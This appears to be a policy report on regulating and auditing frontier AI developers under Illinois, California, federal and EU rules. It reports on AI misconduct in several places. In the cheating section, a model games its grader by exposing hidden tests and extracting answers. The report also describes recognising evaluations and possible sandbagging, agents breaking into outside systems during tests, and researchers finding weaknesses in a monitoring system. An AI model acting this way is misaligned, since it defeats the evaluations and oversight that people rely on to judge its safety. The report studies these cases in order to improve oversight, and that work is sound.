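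If Congress passed the bill, Illinois might accept it in place of its own Act, since the state can designate federal rules that require equivalent audits and incident reports. A developer that chose to follow the federal rules and then broke them would also violate the Illinois Act.

### Government review and the White House Accord

The competing approach is mandatory review by the government, perhaps against the federal minimum standards that ARI proposes. Officials can use classified information about weapons, act on what they find and require developers to cooperate. They also do not need repeat business from the developers they review. The European Union likewise gives a public regulator powers over developers of general AI models.

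Public review would not necessarily be strict or competent. The framework that the Institute for Security and Technology criticized let developers release a model if the government's evaluators missed their deadline. The government would also need to recruit from the same small group of experts as private auditors, usually at lower pay. Private organizations could do most of the testing while officials set the standard and repeat a sample of the work.

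The White House Accord of September 2026 is much less demanding. In it, AI companies promise to use outside auditors, but the agreement is voluntary and sets no penalty for those that do not. An auditor might still find a serious problem, and a company that had made a public promise could be embarrassed into fixing it. But nobody could fine the company for ignoring the auditor, whereas the carbon market at least withheld credits from projects without a certificate.

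### Who would do the supervisor's work

The three designs divide supervisory tasks differently. The federal column in this table describes what the FRONTIER Act would do if it became law.

| Task | Illinois | California's audit laws | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the standard | Legislators choose the subjects; the developer writes the framework | Other state laws and professional bodies; the agency sets criteria for verification organizations | Congress sets a general goal; developers write frameworks and verification organizations choose methods |
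| Gather evidence | An auditor hired by the developer | An auditor, if a company hires one | Auditors and licensed verification organizations |
| Judge compliance | The auditor, and then a court if the state sues | The auditor | Auditors judge compliance; verification organizations judge adequacy |
| Impose the sanction | A court, at the Attorney General's request | The agency can remove auditors from the register, but not punish developers | The courts, at the request of federal or participating state attorneys general |
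| Stop an ongoing danger | Officials using powers from other laws | Officials using powers from other laws | Only a public authority could do this |
| Loss after a bad audit | Bad publicity; up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one | Possibly a weaker defense in court | Up to $1 million per violation per day for breaking transparency or reporting rules |

In all three designs, private bodies do most of the investigating and public bodies keep the power to impose sanctions. Illinois and California don't require anyone outside the company to judge whether its safety plan is good enough. Adding a deposit would strengthen the weakest sanctions, but the company would still be the one judging its own plan.

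Government also remains responsible for handling emergencies. A developer in Illinois that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury from a critical safety incident must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The Act gives that authority no new power to shut down the model.

### Whether there are enough qualified auditors

Critics of these laws doubt that anyone can yet audit AI well. At a hearing on an earlier version of AB 1405, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature" because AI auditing had no objective standards or professional framework for judging auditors. She warned that a register without clear standards would encourage audits of questionable quality and "breed distrust", Citizen Portal reported. The head of the Transparency Coalition replied that businesses could not function without audited financial statements, and that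 registered auditors could create similar confidence in AI.

Bennett's argument is the stronger one on the register. Financial auditors can compare a company's accounts with detailed accounting rules, while AB 1405 requires AI auditors to follow recognized industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". A customer who sees a registration number in an advertisement may assume that California has tested the auditor's competence. The delay from 2027 in earlier versions to 2029 gives standards bodies more time, but they may still not agree on useful standards.

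Lawmakers still have reason to act now, because auditors learn by auditing and few firms will train specialists without assured customers. The Illinois requirement creates steady demand from a small number of companies, so a few good teams might be enough at first. The greater risk is that an accounting firm will meet the legal test by hiring one or two technical experts, then review the documents competently but fail to notice that a model is dangerous.

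Even experienced evaluators may depend on the company they examine. After OpenAI's models took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, METR investigated the incident. The investigation used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article republished by Jerry McNerney's office. To help analyze the incident, METR also used a model from the same family as those involved in the attack.

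METR's findings were not necessarily biased, and the free credits may have allowed it to investigate more thoroughly. But a developer that can stop providing credits can limit what an auditor looks at, and an auditor that relies on the developer's own model might miss errors that the model tends to make or overlook. The rules on fees and financial interests do not clearly cover either problem. A central fund could pay for computing as well as staff, as the one in Gujarat paid for measurements, but developers would still control access to their unreleased models.

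Stricter independence rules would also disqualify some of the people best able to conduct audits. People learn many of the skills needed to assess a frontier model by helping to build one. An engineer who left a developer six months ago might know exactly where to look for problems, but California would bar them from auditing the work they were responsible for, and any shares they kept in the company could disqualify them for longer. They could still audit a competitor if it trusted them with its confidential information.

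## Outside audits under a European regulator

The American audit laws leave most of the investigating to private auditors. In the European Union, a public authority can investigate AI developers itself and call on outside experts for help. Under the EU's AI Act, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose AI models. Providers of the most advanced models must also address "systemic risks", which include cyberattacks, loss of control and chemical or biological incidents, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

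The companies' duties began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. In the meantime the AI Office relied on informal talks about compliance, which worked least well with the larger providers, the ones that probably mattered most. Some smaller providers were forthcoming, but an official said in March 2026 that larger ones had been hesitant to share information (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*).

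### What the Commission can do

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has had four main powers over these providers, under Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101 of the Act.

| Article | Power | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and other information | The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the model and its source code | The information already gathered is insufficient, or the evaluation concerns a systemic risk |
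| 93 | Request that a provider comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | The measure must be necessary and appropriate; a request to reduce a risk must follow an evaluation that raised serious concern |
| 101 | Fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The provider acted intentionally or negligently and has had a chance to respond |

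The Commission can fine a provider for refusing information, refusing access to a model or ignoring a request under Article 93. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies to any company with more than €500 million in turnover. For a developer with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is €600 million. If that developer could save €20 million by skipping tests, even a 4% chance of the maximum fine would make skipping them unprofitable. However, the Commission has to keep fines proportionate, and the EU's Court of Justice can reduce or cancel them. If the fine were €60 million, the chance of receiving it would have to exceed one in three to make skipping the tests unprofitable. In Illinois, a $1 million fine for a first violation would leave most of the saving intact even if the developer were certain to be fined.

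The Commission can also act before it has proved a violation. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedures, it can order interim measures in urgent cases, including keeping a model off the market. Audits and deposits provide no such power. To use it, the Commission needs only a preliminary finding that the provider broke the Act and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

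Under Article 93, a developer in talks with the AI Office can also offer to take specific steps against a systemic risk, and the Commission can make that offer legally binding. The developer could not then drop the commitment by publishing a new framework, as it could under the Illinois Act.

The AI Office still calls informal talks its "first tool of choice". According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Office may use its formal powers if talks are not enough. Starting with talks is sensible when a developer has misunderstood a rule, but a developer that wants to delay could prolong them.

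### Experts chosen by the Commission

An expert appointed under Article 92 works for the Commission, so the developer cannot choose a lenient one. The implementing regulation lets the Commission select experts through an open call, from a standing list or from its scientific panel. The developer can object that an expert lacks independence or skill, but the Commission decides whether to end the appointment.

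The regulation requires the Commission to consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider. The Commission must also consider any contracts the expert had with the developer or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. It weighs these factors, so a recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert.

The Commission can ask for much more access than a customer has, including the model's weights, the infrastructure that runs it, and every level of access that the developer's employees have. The developer must not impose technical limits that seriously hinder the evaluation. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging so that it cannot see which tests the experts run. An auditor working at a developer's offices under the Illinois Act has no comparable right.

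As in the Gujarat experiment, someone other than the company picks the examiner. But the Commission orders evaluations case by case, so officials can send experts where they suspect a problem, while other developers may go years without an evaluation.

The AI Office will need outside help to do this often. Before its powers took effect, it had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). These roughly 40 people have to follow every leading developer. The scientific panel adds 60 independent experts, and the office has appointed an Oxford computer scientist, Alessandro Abate, as its lead scientific adviser, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported in September that the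 Commission is also building secure facilities where it can test advanced models itself.

### External evaluators under the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in 2025, describes how providers can meet their duties under the Act. The Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed it. When the Commission sets a fine, it must take a provider's commitments under the Code into account. A provider that has not signed must show another way that it complies with the Act.

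The code's chapter on safety and security asks signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. A signatory can do without outside evaluators if the model is at least as safe, for that risk, as one that has already been through the full assessment, or if the signatory searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

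The second exception is realistic, given how few people can do this work, but it also lets a developer avoid outside evaluation by making a half-hearted search. A short call for evaluators with modest pay and a demanding contract might attract nobody. The main protection is that the developer must explain to the AI Office, in a report on the model, why it used no outside evaluators. An official who doubts the explanation can ask for the correspondence under Article 91 or order an evaluation under Article 92.

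After a model's release, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable version, unless the exception for similarly safe models applies. This access covers the model's written reasoning, where available, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Access to this last version matters because a model that refuses dangerous requests may still have dangerous abilities, which a user could reach by getting around its safeguards. Signatories may not train their models on the evaluators' tests without permission.

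The developer still chooses these evaluators, so the code keeps the conflict of interest that the Gujarat researchers removed. In an open letter in November 2026, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers argued that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

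### The first formal requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (Mondaq) gives the date as August 29, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) had already reported the requests on August 26.

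Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One went to companies that included developers of some of the most advanced models, and asked about model safety and security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published proper summaries of their training data nor taken part in the informal talks. The Commission confirmed the requests on September 1. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) described them as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation.

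The Commission's tone hardened after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organizations' systems during tests over the summer. On September 11, its spokesman Thomas Regnier warned that the Commission could limit access to AI models or have them recalled if a case was serious enough (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

On November 6, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred, which had affected Europe and which models were involved. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She told reporters in Lisbon that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)).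 The Commission was still analyzing the replies to its first requests, and she mentioned a formal investigation only as a possibility.

An outside auditor would also struggle to find incidents that the developer had missed. An auditor usually sees one client at a time, but the Commission can ask every developer the same questions and compare their answers with complaints from whistleblowers and victims. If Hugging Face reports a break-in that no developer has mentioned, officials know that somebody's monitoring has failed.

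The Act may not cover these incidents. It generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the attack on Hugging Face began during an internal evaluation. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised this problem in October. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, experts thought the Act did not apply, while a Commission official argued that it could if a model escaped its test environment and affected the EU market. At that point the Commission had found no violation and imposed no penalty. If the experts are right, a regulator that can recall a model from sale could do little about the same model while its developer was testing it.

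### Yearly audits of online platforms

The EU has more experience with compulsory audits under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms. Article 37 requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The Commission supervises these companies directly and can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

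The auditor's opinion can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". With either of the last two, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable for them. The platform then has a month to adopt a report on how it will carry out the recommendations. If it rejects any, it must give its reasons and explain how it will comply instead. It must also publish the audit and its response, though it can remove confidential information. A negative opinion doesn't automatically lead to a fine, but it gives the Commission a list of possible violations and the platform's plan for addressing them.

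Under the Commission's detailed audit rules, a negative conclusion on any obligation makes the overall opinion negative. A platform that failed one obligation would get the same overall opinion as a platform that failed 30, so the conclusions on individual obligations are more informative.

Even these can be hard to compare. The platform must give the auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance, and many of the law's requirements are broad. For example, platforms must deal with reports of illegal content in a "timely" manner. If one platform sets itself a limit of 24 hours, another sets a limit of seven days, and both auditors accept their client's benchmark, both platforms could pass. AI developers that write their own frameworks create a similar problem.

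The independence rules also let the platform hire its own auditor. The fee cannot depend on the result, and the auditor cannot have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous year. But the same firm can audit a platform for ten years in a row, compared with three in Gujarat, so it has a valuable client to lose.

The Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, in December 2023. In July 2024 it reached the preliminary view that X's blue check marks deceived users, and that X had broken its duties on advertising transparency and researchers' access to data. Platforms published the first audits only that November, so the case shows that the Commission could find these problems without an audit report, but not that auditors missed them. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025.

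Yearly audits are also too slow for sudden problems. In January 2026, the Commission opened another investigation into X after sexually explicit manipulated images linked to its AI tool Grok appeared on the platform, according to Help Net Security. An auditor might not have reported on the images until many months later.

Auditors may be more useful once the Commission knows what is wrong. Under Article 75 of the Digital Services Act, a platform that has broken certain obligations must draw up a plan to correct the violation, and the plan must include an independent audit of whether the platform carries it out. The Commission decides whether the plan is good enough. The auditor then has to judge only whether the platform followed the plan, which is a narrower question than whether the platform is safe. The findings go to the Commission, which can impose further penalties if the platform did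 not follow the plan.

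## What an auditor of an AI developer can establish

The European Commission can demand access to a model, its weights and its source code, but an examiner with all of these may still be unable to tell whether the model is safe. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes how much an auditor could learn at different depths of examination. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, runs AVERI, an AI verification and evaluation institute.

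The proposal covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended AI behavior, theft of or tampering with models and data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. Auditors would look at the company's models, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

Brundage and his co-authors want audits of whole companies because an accurate audit of one product can still give a misleading picture of the developer. A public chatbot may be well controlled while an internal model with wider permissions is not. The developer may loosen a filter the week after the auditor tested it. The public service may be secure while the servers that store the weights are exposed, so a thief could run the model without any of the safeguards the auditor examined.

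### Four levels of assurance

The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels. The last column gives its estimates from January 2026. The estimates for the two highest levels assumed that significant investment would begin soon.

| Level | Length and access | What the auditor could detect | What the auditor could miss | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off, and some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that take skill to draw out; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment | Now |
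| 2, moderate | Months; a partial view of the model's workings, samples of training and test logs, incident records and staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years; full access to models, staff and decisions | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampered monitoring or hardware; collusion | Possibly early 2027 |
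| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Possibly late 2027 |

The paper recommends level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It counts METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first level 1 audits. Its cost estimates, which it describes as very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for level 1 and about $1 million or more for level 2. The higher levels could cost several million dollars a year.

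These sums are small next to the $20 million compliance cost in the first section's example, so money is probably not the main obstacle. The bigger problem for a deposit scheme is that auditors at levels 1 and 2 assume the company is not actively deceiving them. A developer that skipped its tests and has $25 million at stake has an obvious reason to deceive them, and the audits designed to catch such a developer do not exist yet.

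### One audit from scope to report

Suppose a developer has posted a deposit against its promises to test a new model for dangerous cyber and biological abilities before release and to limit which employees can copy the model's weights. The developer hires an auditor for a level 2 audit.

The contract sets the scope of the audit and what the auditor may see. Then, before it has any results, the auditor writes down its questions, what it will measure and what would count as a failure, so that neither side can change these to suit the results.

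An auditor starts with documents because they show where to look. These include the release checklist, the records of who approved what, and the safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough to use. If the release approval is dated March 1 and the biological test finished on March 3, the auditor has found a violation without testing the model. But the company wrote these documents, and they may describe a process that nobody followed.

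Interviews can give an auditor leads. An engineer might mention, for example, that the team tested an earlier version of the model and did not repeat the tests after further training. The auditor still has to confirm this in the training and test logs.

To check the promise about weights, the auditor can compare the list of authorized employees with the access records. It can also hire penetration testers, who try to break in with the company's permission. The control is weak if they succeed, but a better-funded attacker might still get in even if they fail.

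The auditor tests the model by rerunning a sample of the developer's evaluations, to check that they were done as described, and by running tests of its own. It needs access to the model both with and without safeguards, and it has to confirm that the model it tested is the one customers use, for instance by comparing statistical patterns in the outputs. Evaluators have struggled with tight query limits, models that the developer changed partway through testing, and software faults that appeared only after hours of testing.

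The auditor also has to keep its questions secret, since a developer that sees them can train the model to answer them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot by AVERI and Google DeepMind in which Google could not see the evaluator's prompts.

Under the proposal, the auditor should assume the worst if the developer withholds evidence without a good reason, as financial auditors may. The developer can correct factual errors in a draft, and the auditor records the developer's objections. The final report states the scope, anything left out, the assurance level, the conclusions and the reasoning behind them. The board receives the full report, and the public gets a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair.

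A report of this kind can go out of date within days, so the proposal would attach each certificate to a particular model version and set of safeguards, and downgrade it when either changes. This matters less for a deposit that depends on past conduct, because later changes don't affect whether the developer ran its tests before release.

### Ranking the release conditions

Some facts are much easier to certify than others. The table runs from the easiest to the hardest.

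| Release condition | Main evidence | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The developer published a report | The report | Whether it is true and complete |
| The developer ran a test | Logs and a repeat of some runs | Whether the test was any good |
| A security control works | Attempted break-ins and access records | Attacks that nobody tried |
| A capability lies below a threshold | Repeated tests without safeguards | Whether more skill or computing power would draw out more |
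| The model will behave safely in use | Tests and monitoring of real use | Situations nobody tested, and whether the model recognized the tests |

In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) compared audits of models, of the technical systems around them and of company governance. They judged that findings about models go out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways around safeguards, while governance changes slowly. Model audits were also the most expensive and the most disruptive to releases, though they gave the most direct evidence of danger.

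An auditor can only partly verify security controls, because it can prove that one fails but not that it will always work. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. If developers had to prove that a system had no weaknesses before recovering a deposit, probably none would ever get their money back. It would be fairer to require that the control stop a list of known attacks and that the developer fix any new weakness by a deadline.

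Capability thresholds have the same asymmetry. An auditor that sees a model break into a simulated network knows that the model can do so, but a hundred failures may only mean that the auditor gave it poor instructions. Returning the deposit for a low score would also give the developer a reason to prefer an unskilled auditor. It would be safer to make the deposit's return depend on whether the developer applied the right safeguards once a model crossed the threshold.

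Sometimes the available tests are too easy to measure a model's abilities. Anthropic argued in a February 2026 risk report that its model Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the work of the company's entry-level researchers. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the model had reached the top of the scale on most of the relevant tests, so the claim rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim, partly because the sample was so small and people tend to answer such surveys inaccurately.

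This was a useful adequacy assessment, but it did not establish that Anthropic was wrong about the model. A pass-or-fail certificate cannot record that distinction. If the company bears the burden of proof, as Boyd suggests for deposits, it would forfeit its money for failing to prove something no available test could have settled.

### When the model cheats

A single test can also produce several results. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

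The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, its interim submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's ability depended on how it treated these runs.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
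|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still judged that the model fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI that improves itself, based on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress. This judgment is reasonable as expert advice, but it would be a weak basis for confiscating $100 million.

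If a law required extra security for any model with a time horizon above 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt under METR's usual method and covered under the other two, so two honest auditors could reach opposite verdicts from the same data. Even the exemption under the usual method is uncertain, because that method's interval runs up to 40 hours.

Lawmakers could settle this by writing one method into the rule, but each has a drawback. If cheating counts as failure, a model that cheats more appears less capable, which would help it stay under the limit. Counting cheating as success makes more sense if the worry is what a model could achieve by any means, though some of the tricks may work only in a test. METR also thinks that the wording of the instructions affects how much a model cheats, so the rule would have to specify that wording too.

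### When the model recognizes the test

METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation environment, and reported "substantial situational awareness". A model that can tell a test from real work may behave better during the test, or deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous abilities.

METR found the model's open misbehavior somewhat reassuring, because if OpenAI could detect cheating and attempts to hide it, OpenAI would probably also detect something worse. METR would worry more about a later model that showed far fewer bad tendencies, since training might have taught that model to avoid detection. METR thinks ordinary testing before release cannot distinguish a well-behaved model from one that hides its misbehavior, and that an evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems to tell the difference.

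Even without this problem, good behavior is hard to certify. If a model behaves well in 1,000 independent test runs, the auditor can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than about 0.3% of similar tasks. At that rate, a model that handles a million tasks a day could misbehave up to about 3,000 times daily. And if the model recognized the tests, the auditor learns little from them about how it acts elsewhere. Repeating the tests would not help much, since a second auditor would probably get the same reassuring result. In Gujarat, by contrast, the repeat readings were unannounced. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to sample a model's real work, which requires access to customers' data or to the developer's internal records.

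Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute found that many tests of whether models secretly work against their developers relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions, according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* In one well-known experiment, Anthropic's researchers designed a scenario to make models resort to blackmail and kept closing off the alternatives. This is a legitimate way to learn what a model might do under pressure, but an auditor with enough patience could probably make almost any model fail. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to ensure that results apply outside the settings tested.

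The required deposit increases both when the auditor fails safe models and when it passes unsafe ones. Suppose a behavior test wrongly fails 20% of safe models and passes 70% of unsafe ones. The formula from the first section then gives 1 − 0.2 − 0.7 = 0.1, so a developer that could save $20 million by neglecting safety would have to deposit at least $200 million ($20 million / 0.1). If the auditor only has to check whether the developer ran a named test, and makes each kind of error 2% of the time, the required deposit falls to about $21 million.

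### A threshold that anyone could check

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* tries to define a capability threshold precisely enough for outsiders to verify. For cyberattacks, it uses a simulated company network that an AI agent can take over in 32 steps. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model completed the whole attack at a rate distinguishable from zero.

Claude Opus 4.6 completed none of ten attempts, GPT-5.5 completed two, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed six. Raising the computing budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small units of text a model processes) improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of leveling off. The proposal therefore fixes the budget at 100 million tokens and requires the tester to choose the software and the number of attempts in advance.

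The statistical rule does not protect against a single lucky run, although it is intended to. It triggers when the lower end of an exact confidence interval for the completion rate is above zero, which happens after any success. One success in ten attempts, for example, puts the lower end at about 0.25%.

This may be acceptable, since nobody completes a 32-step attack by accident, but it makes the number of attempts very important. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of completing the attack at least once in ten attempts and a 92% chance in 50. A developer that wanted to avoid the safeguards would ask for only ten attempts. Even if the model fails all ten, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate still extends to 31%.

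This is the limit described in the paper as "verifiable now but not yet enforceable". An independent tester can repeat the attacks, but the danger also depends on who can use the model. Under the paper's illustrative assumptions, keeping the extra expected harm below $1 billion a year would require safeguards that cut effective exposure to about 1.5% of its level under open public access. Only the developer has the records needed to check that, so enforcement would require the public body with audit powers mentioned in the first section.

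Cyberattacks are also an easier case than biological weapons, for which the paper proposes no number because there was too little evidence. A deposit could therefore back an obligation to run biological tests, but not an obligation to achieve a particular score.

### Who the evaluators are and who pays them

Few organizations can do this work. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated that a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 employees, and Apollo Research, which specializes in deceptive behavior by models, had 15 to 20. Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff.

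Developers usually choose their evaluators and negotiate confidential contracts with them. The evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks to do their work, and often get only days. Philanthropy and the developers fund them. According to Stan Ventures, OpenAI pays assessors or subsidizes their computing costs, and says that the payment never depends on the findings.

An evaluator can depend on a developer more for access than for fees. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind the state's auditor register, said evaluators had confided to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". Even an evaluator that takes no money from a developer can lose its most important source of information by being too critical.

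OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR said that the staff were checking for confidential information and that it had not changed its conclusions or tone in response. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on private information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

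An auditor can obtain better terms. METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first such report, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. According to METR (2026), the companies could decide which private evidence it disclosed but had no editorial control. The report assessed companies rather than individual models, and METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, regardless of companies' release schedules.

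Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compared the present market to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds could shop for the rating they wanted. She proposed that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common pool, much as the Gujarat researchers did. Anthropic has endorsed the idea. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned that companies tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only to satisfy the law. A deposit might make this worse, because a company gains nothing more once it has the certificate.

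### Evaluators inside the companies

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, but neither promise settled what the evaluators could publish.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over publication as recently as October 5. The companies feared that embedded staff might carry secrets to their rivals. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it already knew would control their own conclusions, but it kept the right to approve reports from firms new to the work. OpenAI said it wanted to remove confidential details, not approve whole reports.

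The eventual terms were better than those talks suggested. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* describes METR's arrangement with Anthropic. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, covers the agreements OpenAI signed with the evaluators METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Announced October 15 | Agreement signed November 16 |
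| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk evaluators, except for customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can remove details in narrow categories set in advance | Two reports; OpenAI can request the removal of confidential details, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |
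| Disputes | METR can say publicly that Anthropic removed too much | Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions |

Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so. Readers would then know that something is missing, which is more than most earlier reports offered, but a public authority deciding whether to return a deposit would need to see the missing evidence.

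thezvi welcomed OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argued that selected access falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. METR's access at Anthropic is broader, though still less than level 3, at which an auditor could examine anything. Staffing is another limit. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. This seems right if the aim is to cover the whole company, but six people can do a good deal with a narrow question, as the three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring showed with two.

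Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was more questionable. It picked Faculty, the consulting firm Accenture's specialist AI business, and will pay for the work directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. The Enron case in financial auditing supports their argument. Before Enron collapsed, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was earning $27 million from consulting for the company and $25 million from auditing it.

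Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and that one said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account. Whoever is right, auditors will learn much less from interviews if employees fear for their jobs.

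### When outside tests cause harm

Evaluators often have to switch off a model's safeguards to find out the worst it can do, and this makes the test dangerous. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that three of its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. An outside evaluator's misconfigured test environment had let the models reach the internet, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* (2026). Anthropic later resumed outside testing with new controls.

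OpenAI (2026) reported similar incidents in August at two of its outside testing partners, where its models acted outside the intended boundaries. It attributed them to how the partners had set up and controlled the tests, combined with the models' growing abilities.

If a law makes such tests a condition for returning a deposit, more organizations will run powerful models without safeguards. Some of these will be small auditing firms that could not pay for the harm from a serious accident, so auditors may be judgment-proof too. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that auditors who fear lawsuits could turn down the most dangerous systems, and suggests limited legal protection for those that follow good practice. Someone else, most plausibly the developer, would then have to be liable, or the victims would bear the loss. The law would also need to extend the certificate deadline when a developer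 suspends testing after an accident. Otherwise the developer could lose its deposit for stopping a test that had become unsafe.

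## Which features carry over to AI

The table compares frontier AI with the environmental cases, including coal mining, on six questions that affect whether a deposit and an audit can enforce an obligation.

| Question | Logging | Mines and wells | Carbon credits | Factory pollution | Frontier AI |
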